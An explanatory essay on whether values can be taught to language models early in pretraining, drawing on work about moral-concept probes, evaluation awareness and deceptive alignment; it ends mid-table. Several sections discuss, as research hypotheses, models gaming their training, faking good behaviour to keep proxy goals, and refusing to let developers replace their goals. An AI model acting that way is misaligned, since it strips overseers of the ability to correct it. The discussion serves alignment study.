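# Conceptual prerequisites for teaching language models values early in training

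## What is the objection to training values early?

Companies that build large language models try to give them values, such as honesty, a reluctance to help with harm and an acceptance of human oversight. They mostly do this late in training, once the model has nearly all of its knowledge and skill. Some researchers propose starting at the beginning instead. The objection is that a model at the beginning of its training does not represent honesty or harm at all, so training has nothing to attach a value to.

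### Next-token training and its stages

Training starts from a network whose parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its output, are random. Software cuts a very large text collection into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure scores it on the token that did come next. For a text of T tokens the penalty, or loss, is

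L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1})]

A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and the cycle repeats. The loss formula doesn't refer to truth or harm. If a model comes to represent either, it does so because that helps it predict text.

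Pretraining is the long first stage, and it consists almost entirely of this procedure. Midtraining is the last part of pretraining, or a short stage after it, in which developers use selected data and usually lower the learning rate (the size of each shift). Post-training then turns the model into an assistant through fine-tuning on example dialogues, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Developers divide these stages differently. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model with five stages before post-training: general text, then better data at a falling learning rate, then three stages that add records of agents carrying out tasks and increase the length of text the model can take in. The model's developers compared checkpoints (copies saved during training) from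 different stages, some taken two thirds of the way through a stage. Researchers can test the objection by examining what the model represents at each checkpoint.

### Representing a property and valuing it

A concept here means an internal representation that tracks a property, such as harm, across different wordings and that the model can use. A value is a stable disposition to choose in favour of something. A person can easily have a concept without the related value. A swindler, for example, understands deception very well but does not value honesty.

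Language models also represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt) of three chat models. At the last token of the user's request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to give the wrong response. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. The researchers then took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Adding the "harmfulness" direction to the activations pushed the answer towards yes, while adding the "refusal" direction left it at no. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts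 designed to get around a model's safety training, weakened the refusal signal but left the representation of harm largely in place.

Refusal involves less than holding a value, and the experiment used finished assistants rather than models early in training. Still, the result shows that a model can represent harm and help with it anyway, so having a concept is not enough to have the corresponding value. The objection to early training depends on a different claim, that a model cannot have the value without the concept, which the experiment does not settle.

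### Why start early at all

A model learns most of its patterns of reasoning before post-training, from authors of every kind. In *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), Aydin, Cyron and colleagues regard values added in post-training as a surface layer that users can easily bypass, and they want a commitment to values from the first training token onward. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues add that pretraining covers a far broader range of situations than post-training, and that what a model learns first can have lasting effects. A model may also resist later attempts to correct its goals. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Joe Carlsmith uses the term situational awareness for a model's understanding of the world in general, of what its training rewards, and of the fact that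 it is a model in training. His example is a model that has come to want gold coins for all time, when its developers wanted it to care only about coins within the current task. Carlsmith argues that before the model has situational awareness, developers can often offer it a trade between coins now and coins later and train against the wrong choice. Afterwards the model may decline the trade as part of a strategy, and the training no longer corrects the goal.

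### The objection, premise by premise

Suppose developers want to teach "do not deceive" to a model early in pretraining, when it tracks only which words tend to follow which. They add many sentences like "The assistant does not deceive people." The model lowers its loss by raising the probability of "deceive" after "does not", which is all it can learn from these sentences at this stage. Now suppose a man is selling a car that has been in a flood. He truthfully tells the buyer that it has had one careful owner, but doesn't mention the flood. Neither "deceive" nor the words that usually surround it appear in the conversation, so a model that tracks only word sequences has no way to connect the seller's remark with what the rule forbids.

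Generalised, the argument has this form:

1. Training can instil a value only if the model represents what the value is about.
2. Representations of deception, harm or oversight arrive only as the model becomes capable.
3. That capability comes close to the point at which the model can game its training, that is, behave well because it understands that it is in training and not because it holds the value.
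4. So there is little or no useful interval in which to train values.

The objection depends on three quantities. Let c be the point in training at which the concept is usable, g the point at which the model can game its training, and n the amount of training needed to instil the value once the concept is there. The objection holds if g − c is smaller than n. This doesn't require c and g to coincide, and even a short interval would be long enough if n were small. It may well be small, since the value text that Minder and colleagues wrote came to about 2.7 billion tokens in a run of 500 billion.

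Premise 1 is appealing because of how gradient descent works. Each step slightly strengthens or weakens what the network already computes. If some part of the network responds to cases of deception, training examples can tie a disposition to that part. Otherwise, they tie it to whatever else in the network responds to the examples, which early in training means patterns of wording.

Even advocates of early training accept part of premise 2. Aydin and colleagues concede that basic language ability must come first, and their proposed curriculum puts simple definitions of honesty early and hard ethical dilemmas late. But the concepts may not require much capability. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports that in a model with 1 billion parameters, linear probes could separate moral words by training step 1,000, and moral meaning that depends on how words combine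 by about step 5,000. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether a property can be read from them. The model does not necessarily use what a probe can read, so these steps are best taken as the earliest candidates for c.

Premise 3 is the least secure of the three. To game its training, a model needs situational awareness and a goal that training would otherwise change, and it must recognise that behaving well now protects that goal. Researchers have mostly measured only whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, derived a direction in activation space from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In all six models they tried, this direction separated real chat prompts from benchmark questions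 to some degree. In Olmo 3, a model family with public checkpoints from each stage of training, the distinction was already present at the end of pretraining and grew clearer after fine-tuning on dialogues. One ingredient of gaming was therefore present before post-training, as the objection predicts, but a single checkpoint from the end of pretraining cannot show how early it formed.

Other evidence suggests that most of the ability develops later. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random test above a random piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored close to 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, and people scored 0.819. Instruction tuning, which is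 part of post-training, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. Some of this modest ability was a reaction to the look of benchmark questions, since the best score fell to 0.622 on prompts in which format and purpose varied independently.

Frontier models have gone further. Heidari and colleagues cite a case where an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one such model because it so often stated that it was being evaluated. But that model had already finished training. If post-training supplies most of the skill, then most of pretraining comes before g, and premise 3 fails for the stage that advocates of early training want to use.

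### Three conclusions of different strength

People who accept the premises may draw very different conclusions from them. It helps to distinguish these conclusions because an experiment that supports one can count against another.

The mildest objection is that early value training is wasted. The sentences about not deceiving shift some word probabilities, later training overwrites the shift, and the developers have lost only time and computing power. This objection depends on premises 1 and 2 but not on any claim about gaming. Suppose two models received the same value text and the same post-training, but one received the value text early and the other late. The objection would gain support if they turned out equally honest, and lose support if the early one did better on cases like the flooded car that appeared in neither model's training. Existing comparisons give mixed evidence. *Alignment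 Pretraining* (2026) found that adding value text only in the final 10% of the base model's training gave most of the benefit, whereas Minder and colleagues found that starting at the first token gave gains that a late start did not. Yet in their early-start runs the value text continued to the end of pretraining, long after the relevant concepts had probably formed, so the first stretch could still have been wasted. A sharper test would put the value text only in the first few per cent of training.

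A more worrying conclusion is that early training does harm by fixing a proxy, a simpler property that matches the intended one in the training data but not elsewhere. The model learns to avoid "deceive", "lie" and the words that usually appear near them, and this habit stays the same when a real concept of deception forms later. Such a model would avoid outright lies but write the car seller's speech without hesitation. Evidence for this would be an early-trained model that matches a late-trained one on flagrant lies, does worse on misleading truths, and needs a lot of further training to catch up. If the gap closed without special effort as the model became more capable, that would count against the claim. The same stretch of training also can't be both wasted and harmful, since a lesson that leaves no trace can't fix a proxy. Anyone who argues for harm therefore has to accept that early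 training instils something durable.

The most sweeping conclusion is that no interval exists. On this view, by the time the model can tell the car seller's half-truth from an honest remark, it can also work out that its developers are grading it on honesty, and answer accordingly. This conclusion counts against waiting as much as against starting early, and it needs premise 3. Checkpoints where a usable concept of deception and signs of gaming appear together would support it, and a long run of checkpoints with the concept but no gaming would refute it. Small models look more likely to show the concept without the gaming. A 1-billion-parameter model has some sensitivity to moral meaning early in pretraining, while models of up to 2 billion parameters could barely tell a test from real use when Nayan and colleagues asked them.

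However, that comparison makes the case for an interval look stronger than it is, because it measures the moral concept with a probe and test recognition by behaviour, and probes generally detect more. When Nayan and colleagues probed activations instead, mainly in two small Gemma models, the probes still separated the two contexts almost perfectly under rewordings that pushed the models' own answers below chance. A fair test would use the same kind of measure for both and follow a much larger model through pretraining.

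### The rival picture: concept and value from the same text

All of this assumes that a model learns a concept first and the value attached to it afterwards. The main alternative is that the model learns both together, from the same text.

Minder and colleagues use this alternative. They took about 10% of the documents in a pretraining collection and had another model insert a short first-person reflection at a random point in each, commenting on the preceding text in light of a written list of principles. The model in training learns to predict both the document and the reflection. In their account, it learns what the world is like from the document and what the assistant values from the reflection. In the flooded car example, the document is the story, and the reflection might read, "Nothing he told her was false, but he left her believing the car was sound. I would have mentioned the flood."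 To predict that second sentence well, and to predict something different after a story about an honest mistake, the model has to track who believes what and who intended it. Training on the value text therefore pushes the model to form the concept. Premise 1 may be true of the finished value without giving a reason to delay the training, because gradient descent builds new representations as well as adjusting existing ones.

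In one of their smaller experiments, on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, they kept the reflections but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents around them. Most of the improvement in following the written principles disappeared. This fits the idea that the lesson works when the model learns description and judgement together. But it is one comparison at a small scale, and removing the harmful text also removes knowledge that the model may need for other reasons.

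Models seem to acquire moral concepts without any such help, which counts against the rival picture. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate internal directions for five kinds of moral concern in models trained only to predict the next token of ordinary web text. It also found that post-training rewired this structure but did not create it. If models learn the concept of deception from ordinary text anyway, developers could wait until they have it and then teach the value, with less risk that the models learn a proxy instead. A defender of early training has to show some further advantage in learning the concept and the value together, such as making the value harder to separate from the knowledge, as Aydin and colleagues expect.

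The disagreement is about what happens to a crude early value as the concept behind it improves. A model's first concept of deception might cover only flat contradictions of fact, and its disposition to avoid deception would be equally narrow. If the disposition is tied to the concept, it should widen when the concept grows to include misleading silence, like the car seller's, but if it is tied to the words the concept first came with, it will stay narrow.

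## Why might values have to wait for understanding?

Before large language models existed, AI theorists worried that developers might set a machine's values too early to get them right, and then find it too late to correct them. They had in mind a machine whose programmers would write a goal into its code and which would then become more intelligent by itself. They assumed that the goal would come first and understanding later. Language models mostly learn in the opposite order, and much of the recent disagreement is about how much that helps.

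### Goals set before the machine understands them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the dilemma in *Superintelligence* (2014). While a machine is unintelligent, it may be unable to represent any value that means something to people, in which case its programmers cannot give it one. If they wait until it is superintelligent, it may be able to stop them from changing its motives. The objection restates this dilemma for language models in premise 2, that the concepts arrive only with capability, and premise 3, that this capability comes close to the ability to game training.

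*Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, suggests that a machine would probably acquire its concepts by interacting with the world for a while, so it would have to be running, and pursuing some goal, before it could understand human values. The guide offers this as a possible reason why Bostrom did not rely on leaving the machine switched off until it understood them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, illustrated how badly an early goal can go wrong. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wants to save their mother from a burning building and wishes for her to be further from its centre. A device that grants exactly this wish may throw her out of the building.

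It seems that a more intelligent device would know better. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* that knowing better would not help. A simple model of a goal-directed machine shows why. The machine chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σₛ p(s | a) · U(s)

Here p(s | a) is the machine's estimate of the chance that action a leads to outcome s, and U(s) is the number its programmers assigned to that outcome. Everything the machine learns goes into p. If it discovers that its user wanted the mother alive, its predictions about the user improve, but U stays the same. If the programmers then offer to replace U with V, the goal they had in mind, the machine uses U to evaluate accepting the offer, as it would any other action. Pursuing V will usually lead to outcomes that score lower on U, so the machine refuses if it can.

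Bensinger also considered an instruction to drop the first goal and become friendly once the machine understands friendliness. But somebody has to code that instruction too, before anything in the machine understands it. As Barnett (2023) stresses in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger was describing a machine that follows faulty code exactly, not one that knows its orders and disobeys them.

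This argument supports premise 3 because it explains why a clever machine would have a motive to resist correction. Its weakest assumptions are that p and U are separate and that someone writes U by hand. Gradient descent sets all the parameters of a language model together, and it changes them whether or not the model would approve. The model can only protect a goal by controlling how it behaves in training, which requires the situational awareness that Carlsmith describes in *Scheming AIs*. A bad early goal therefore doesn't close the interval by itself.

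Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thought it unrealistic to picture AI as a literal-minded genie, such as a machine that puts everyone on a dopamine drip when told to maximise human pleasure. *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (Sotala, 2015) explains his reasoning. Real programmers would begin with requests like putting a red block on a green block and move on to harder ones. A machine that took instructions literally would presumably fail at many ordinary tasks long before anyone put it in charge of human happiness. Ben Goertzel, writing for the technology think tank IEET, generalises Loosemore's thesis to say that a machine that has learned certain values from its teachers, and acts on them in many contexts, probably holds them everywhere.

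On this view the goal and the understanding develop together, so nobody has to fix the goal first. Like the idea that a language model learns the concept and the value from the same text, this view denies that premise 1 gives a reason to wait. But good behaviour in many contexts is weak evidence that a machine is not gaming its training, since a machine that was gaming it would behave well in those contexts too.

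### Motivational scaffolding

Bostrom considered an approach he called motivational scaffolding, in which understanding comes before values. The programmers first give the machine simple interim goals that they can specify exactly in code. It pursues these while it learns about the world. Once its concepts are good enough to express what people value, the programmers replace the interim goals with the real ones.

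Scaffolding has to replace the interim goals after c, when a concept becomes usable, and before g, when the model can game its training. It therefore accepts premises 1 and 2 and relies on premise 3 being false. Bostrom recognized the risk that the machine can be expected to resist losing its interim goals, because it pursues them for their own sake.

Current practice looks much like scaffolding. Developers first train a model to predict text, and most add values only once it has a rich set of concepts. The comparison fails if a pretrained model has no goal to defend. Gradient descent makes the model good at predicting text but doesn't necessarily give it the goal of continuing to do so, and without that goal it has no motive to resist post-training.

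Early value training is supposed to instill the intended value from the start, so that developers don't have to replace a temporary one later. But a model that is too crude to learn the intended value might learn to avoid certain words instead. Developers would then have to replace this unintended scaffold, and if avoiding those words had become a final goal for the model, they would face the resistance that Bostrom expected.

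The computer scientist Ernest Davis rejects the premise that makes scaffolding necessary. In a review that *Superintelligence 20* quotes, he argues that understanding human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI, and that a machine needs this understanding anyway to follow a story or to manipulate people, since one that seemed wholly amoral would manipulate them badly. Davis proposes choosing a group of admirable people who have died and instructing the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. His argument accepts that only a capable machine can understand ethics, but denies premise 3, because the machine would gain that understanding before it became dangerous. Davis also sees no technical difficulty in getting a machine to follow a morality that it understands. This is the weak point in his argument, because Bensinger's machine understands morality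 perfectly well but doesn't follow it.

### What happens to a goal when its concepts change

A model taught a value early in training will keep changing the concepts that value depends on. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) treats this problem formally. De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment, including the kinds of thing it recognises. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may contain no clearly defined atoms, leaving it unable to work out how well a given state meets its goal.

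De Blanc proposes translating the goal. Let U₀ be the value the agent gave to each state in the old ontology, and let φ(t | s) be the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t. The value of s is then

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U₀(t)

To find φ, he looks for two translations, one in each direction, that let either ontology be used in place of the other. Translating a state into the other ontology, predicting the result of an action there and translating that result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting it in the original ontology. Both ontologies should also predict the same observations.

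De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc ran a search ten times from random starting values, and the table shows the best translation found. The last column shows what the same translation would do to a different goal, standing second from the left.

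| New position | Corresponding old position | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was second from left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal stays the same because the right-hand end is easy to recognise in both ontologies. The other goal becomes less precise, and the agent now partly values a position that its old ontology didn't include.

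Deception is more like the second goal. Suppose a model first sorts remarks only into true and false, and is trained to avoid the false ones. Later it learns to distinguish lies, honest mistakes, misleading truths and candid remarks. A translation that preserves structure matches misleading truths with "true", their nearest equivalent in the old scheme. The car seller's remark about one careful owner then counts as acceptable because the original value was too narrow, even though the translation worked properly.

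This supports the claim that a value keeps the faults of the concepts in which it was first learned, which gives some support to the view that early training does harm. It does not support the stronger claim in premise 1, since the agent had a definite value before it had the better concepts. The analogy with a language model is also loose. De Blanc's agent changes its ontology all at once and is taught nothing more about its goal, whereas gradient descent changes concepts and dispositions together, and later examples can teach the model that half-truths count as deception. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally practical for large ontologies.

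He also mentions that programmers could avoid the need for translation by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the ontology changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because the signal only stands in for what the programmers want, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. An aversion to the word "deceive" would also be durable, because the word would stay the same when the ontology changed.

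### Pretraining changes the order

The people who worked on these arguments mostly expected machines to master language late. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone else's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that remark were right, a machine that could understand instructions as people meant them would already be nearly impossible to correct, and premise 3 would hold almost automatically. Barnett guesses that this expectation explains part of MIRI's pessimism. He quotes Bensinger acknowledging that neither Bensinger nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched people in general scientific ability.

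Barnett's argument depends on separating two problems: obtaining a function that rates how good or bad an outcome is about as well as an ordinary person would, and making an AI act on that function. He thinks GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was close to solving the first, because it gave sensible answers to ethical questions and followed the intention behind a request. A developer could ask such a model whether an outcome is good and use the answer. This requires more than understanding, since a model that understands human values might still lie about them or stay silent.

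This counts against premise 3, because the concepts appear well before the capabilities that MIRI feared. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and the evidence comes from a finished, post-trained assistant. It shows that a model can have usable moral concepts without being superintelligent, but it cannot show that a model has them in the first few per cent of pretraining. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that today's AIs have to understand helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early, because their training begins with a vast amount of human writing. "Early" here covers all of pretraining, so it is too broad to settle when within pretraining to begin teaching values.

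David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* gives the most detailed version of the argument from order. Deceptive alignment means gaming training to pursue a different goal later. Wheaton says this requires a model to have four things: goals about the outside world, goals that extend beyond the current training episode, an understanding of what its developers want, and situational awareness. He argues that ordinary pretraining is unlikely to produce long-term goals or situational awareness.

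One of his reasons concerns how gradient descent works. Suppose, as a simplification, that gaming improves performance in proportion to a × h, where a is the model's awareness of its training and h is how far into the future its goals reach. If both are zero, a small increase in only one of them brings no improvement, so the benefits of gaming don't lead gradient descent to increase either.

Awareness might grow for other reasons, though. Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, points out that a model has to learn a lot about machine learning to predict machine learning papers, and that knowing its own situation could help it answer questions about itself. Once *a* is above zero, a longer horizon starts to bring a benefit in the formula. Wheaton's second argument covers this case. Gaming benefits the model only if it values what it can get after training more than what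 it gives up during training, and pretraining is very long. A slightly longer horizon would still be far too short to help, so gradient descent would have to lengthen the horizon a lot with no improvement along the way.

Wheaton's reasoning seriously challenges premise 3 when models are pretrained on ordinary text, but it is weaker when developers add other material. The 30-billion-parameter model in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* learned from records of agents carrying out tasks before post-training. Such records may teach a model to pursue goals over many steps and to recognise what kind of system it is.

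Wheaton relies on the model having the relevant concepts before post-training. Suppose the developers want the model to follow instructions within ethical limits, but it has a flawed understanding of those limits. If its goal is to do what it thinks the developers want, it cannot pretend to share their goal, because it can't tell its own goal from theirs. When the flaw leads to a bad answer, training corrects the concept, which also improves the goal. A model with a separate goal, such as making paperclips, can use even a flawed understanding of the developers' wishes to pretend to share their goal, and a better understanding only makes it pretend more skilfully.

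Wheaton thinks the first case is far more likely in a pretrained model, because using an existing concept is easier than building and maintaining a separate goal. He puts the chance of deceptive alignment in transformative AI at under 1%. But his argument depends on training examples where the intended goal and its imitations lead to different scores. If graders miss the half-truth about the flooded car, they will reward it, and the model's concept of honesty won't improve, however well its goal is tied to that concept.

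Wheaton is optimistic about alignment because pretraining normally gives a model an understanding of what its developers want before it forms goals. He thinks the most dangerous case is a proxy goal that forms before that understanding. His optimism therefore does not carry over to training values early, and his argument is a reason to wait until pretraining has given the model that understanding.

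### Knowing a value and holding it

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose go further in *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from future AI at only 1%, according to *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* by Byrnes (2023), who is much more pessimistic. They also claim that human values are easy to learn. Nate Soares of MIRI replied in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that this confuses knowing what people want with caring about it. He had always expected AI to be able to work out what people want, and thought the hard part was making it care. People, for example, know that evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, but they use birth control anyway.

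Pope answered that Soares had missed the point, which was about the order in which a model learns things. He and Belrose argued that human values are easy for a model to learn and to connect to its decisions. As models become more capable, developers would therefore reach an aligned one before one that could destroy civilisation. Pope also rejected the comparison with evolution, because evolution and gradient descent work through different mechanisms.

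If Pope is right about both halves of the claim, premise 3 fails. The first half is better supported. Pretraining loss falls when a model predicts moral judgements more accurately, so training steadily pushes the model towards good moral concepts. But the loss does not depend on which side the model would take, because the model has to predict both the swindler's next sentence and the honest man's. The connection between moral concepts and decisions has to come from somewhere else, such as post-training or the value text that Minder and colleagues added.

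Soares's reply affects n, the amount of training a value needs once the model has the concept, but not premises 1 and 2. If a model that understands a concept needs little further training to care about it, n is small and even a short interval is long enough. If caring takes much separate training, developers could run out of time even when the model learns the concept early. Neither Soares nor Pope gives a figure for n, and arguments from analogy are unlikely to produce one.

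Training may also connect decisions to the wrong concept even when the right one is available, as Sam Marks pointed out in a comment on Byrnes's post. Suppose a model learned in pretraining that human overseers have a thumbs-up button, and that in all its later training the overseers pressed the button exactly when they were happy. The model might come to value people's happiness or the pressing of the button, since it understands both, both are simple, and both fit the training data equally well. If button presses stop matching happiness and the model is rewarded for looking good to the overseers, already having a concept of happiness helps even less. So even if a model needs a certain concept to learn a value (premise 1), having the concept gives little assurance that it will learn that value.

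### If proxies come first

Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, makes the most developed case that a model will have poor substitutes for its intended goal when it learns about its training. He starts from an agent whose designers trained it to collect a gold coin in a game. The coin was always at the right edge of the screen, so the agent learned to go right. Hubinger expects any model to pick up many such substitutes early. Training in varied situations then improves them, as it would if the designers moved the coin.

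One route to a well-behaved model is for its proxies to become perfect before it understands that it is in training. It then gains nothing from pretending, because its goal already matches what the training rewards. Hubinger considers this unlikely for a complicated goal, because each improvement to a proxy brings a smaller gain than the last, and gradient descent will not finish perfecting the proxies while the model's understanding of the world is easier to improve. He expects understanding to improve faster than the proxies, and notes that developers use far more computing power on pretraining, which mostly teaches a model about the world, than on fine-tuning, which mostly improves its proxies.

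The model then knows more about what its developers want than its proxies reflect. Gradient descent can improve performance by connecting behaviour to that knowledge, and Hubinger sees two main ways this could happen. In one, a pointer to the developers' wishes replaces the proxies. The pointer has to be right, and he compares the problem to a duckling following the first thing it sees instead of its mother. In the other, the proxies become long-term goals, and the model behaves as its developers want during training so that it can keep them, like the model in Carlsmith's example that wants gold coins for all time. Hubinger thinks this second change is smaller and improves performance more. It also preserves the proxies, because once the model behaves well for strategic reasons, its performance no longer depends on what it ultimately wants.

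This argument is the best theoretical support for premise 3 and for the view that an early proxy can last. Wheaton disputes the crucial step because he sees no reason for gradient descent to lengthen the time horizon of a model's goals when a slightly longer horizon gains nothing. Hubinger applies the argument only to complicated goals. He would bet, without great confidence, that pretraining alone does not produce deceptive models, because predicting text is a simple objective. On his account, the danger therefore arises mainly in later training, and most of pretraining comes before g.

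The argument also assumes that the path of training matters. Hubinger calls training highly path-dependent if early events shape the final model, and cites experiments in which fine-tuning the same language model on the same data gave very different behaviour on new tasks. With low path dependence, training reaches much the same result whatever happened first. His example is a network that appears to learn nothing useful about arithmetic for a long time and then settles on the exact method. He leans slightly towards low path dependence, and still thinks deception is likely in that case, but for a different reason. A great many long-term goals would produce good behaviour in training, and very few of them are the intended one. Deception is less likely if training favours fast computation, because a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning each time it acts.

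Path dependence matters even more for early value training than for Hubinger's own question. Early lessons have little lasting effect unless path dependence is high, and in that case a bad early value could persist just as a good one could. It is therefore inconsistent to expect benefits from starting early while assuming that any early mistakes will disappear.

Advocates of early training can answer part of Hubinger's argument. He describes how gradient descent divides its improvements when developers leave the training data unchanged. Adding text about values changes that division because it makes better proxies more useful for the model's predictions from the start. However, such text cannot supply a distinction that the model is unable to draw.

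Ordinary pretraining protects against the old problem because the model learns human concepts before anyone gives it a goal. Starting value training before those concepts exist removes this protection, at least for a while, and puts a language model in something like the position of Bostrom's machine. How much this matters depends on how soon the concepts form. If a model can represent deception after 1% of pretraining, waiting for that concept delays value training very little. If the concept takes most of pretraining to form, the developer has to choose between starting late and spending a long time teaching lessons that the model may misunderstand.

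## When does a model come to represent harm and wrongdoing?

Researchers test checkpoints with linear probes to find out when moral concepts form. In the one small model they have followed closely, signs of moral meaning appear within the first 0.5% of pretraining. It is harder to tell how much of a moral concept the model has by then, because a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with morality.

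### How a linear probe works

Take the sentences "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A researcher feeds each one to a checkpoint and records the activations at one layer, which is one of the stages through which the network processes a text. In the model discussed below, every token has 2,048 activations at each layer. Averaging them over the tokens gives a single list of 2,048 numbers, h, for the sentence. The probe then computes

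p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of 2,048 weights, b is a single number and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher adjusts w and b on a few hundred labelled sentences until p is close to 1 for the morally loaded ones and close to 0 for the neutral ones. The model itself doesn't change. Since the probe has more weights than it has training sentences, it can fit almost any labels, so the accuracy that counts is its accuracy on sentences it has not seen. Guessing scores 0.5.

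Even high accuracy on new sentences may show only that the words differ. "Betrayed" and "greeted" produce different activations in any network that can tell words apart, so the probe only has to learn that "betrayed" and words like it belong on one side. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probes on a network with random parameters averaged 0.586 on pairs like this one, presumably because even an untrained network gives each word its own pattern of activations. The labels also only separate moral sentences from neutral ones, so a perfect probe would detect that a sentence concerns a moral matter without distinguishing right from wrong.

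The earliest study to follow such probes through pretraining is open to this doubt. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined 360 checkpoints of Amber, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained probes at all 32 layers for five properties, including whether a statement about a minority group was toxic and whether a sentence expressed a stereotype. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers. They concluded that a model early in pretraining can already distinguish these concepts. However, they split the sentences randomly into training and test sets, so the same telltale words could appear in both. One of the five properties, which they called robustness, was whether a sentence had 5% of its letters randomly switched between upper and lower case, so a probe can evidently score well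 on something unrelated to meaning.

### Separating moral meaning from moral words

One remedy is to measure the lexical floor, which is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only which words a sentence contains. Orion Reblitz-Richardson's *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* used a classifier that counts words, gives more weight to rare ones and ignores their order. On 240 loaded-word pairs, such as "betrayed" and "greeted", the floor was 0.86.

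 The model's activations eventually allowed 0.96, which is only ten points better than a word count.

Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 further pairs in which the verb stays the same and the context decides whether the act is good or bad. A filter kept out 47 strong words such as "murder" and "torture". These context pairs come in four types, with 50 of each:

| What differs | Example | Lexical floor |
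|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to protect / humiliate her younger brother | 0.64 |
| Target | He gave the last loaf of bread to the hungry / wealthy stranger | 0.59 |
| Consequence | He kept the secret to keep his sister safe / hurt | 0.61 |
| Role | The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent / guilty prisoner | 0.57 |

The floor for all 200 pairs together was 0.63. It can't easily fall to 0.5, because the two items in each pair must differ by at least one word, and that word is a clue.

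Held-out transfer is a stricter test. The researcher trains the probe on three of the types and tests it on the fourth, which shares almost no changed words with the others. Learning that "humiliate" marks the worse sentence therefore doesn't help the probe with the judge and the prisoner. At the model's final checkpoint, the probe averaged 0.848 on this test, ranging from 0.80 to 0.91 depending on the type left out, while the word-only classifier scored 0.598. The probe scored only slightly higher, 0.858, when its training data included all four types.

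The activations therefore carry information that a list of the words does not, though it may fall short of moral meaning. A trained network gives words with similar meanings, such as "humiliate" and "hurt", similar activations, whereas a word count treats them as unrelated. So a probe could transfer by detecting how unpleasant the changed word is, without combining it with the rest of the sentence. The target pairs count against this explanation, at least in the published examples, because "wealthy" is a more pleasant word than "hungry" but belongs to the worse sentence, and transfer was still at least 0.80 for every type. A classifier that used the network's stored vector for each word, before any context, would be a stricter baseline and could settle the question.

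### The timeline in a small model

These experiments use OLMo 2 1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its models' checkpoints. Reblitz-Richardson tested 37 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 training steps from 0 to 36,000. According to Ai2's page for these checkpoints, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, 10,000 steps cover 21 billion tokens, so the checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart and the whole series covers about 76 billion.

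Converting this into a share of pretraining is harder because the sources give different lengths for the full run. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* puts the final checkpoint at about 2.2 trillion tokens. Ai2, the model's developer, gives 4 trillion in *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, its description of the model, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The developer's figure is more likely to be right, but the table shows both.

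| Step | Tokens | Share of 4 trillion | Share of 2.2 trillion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
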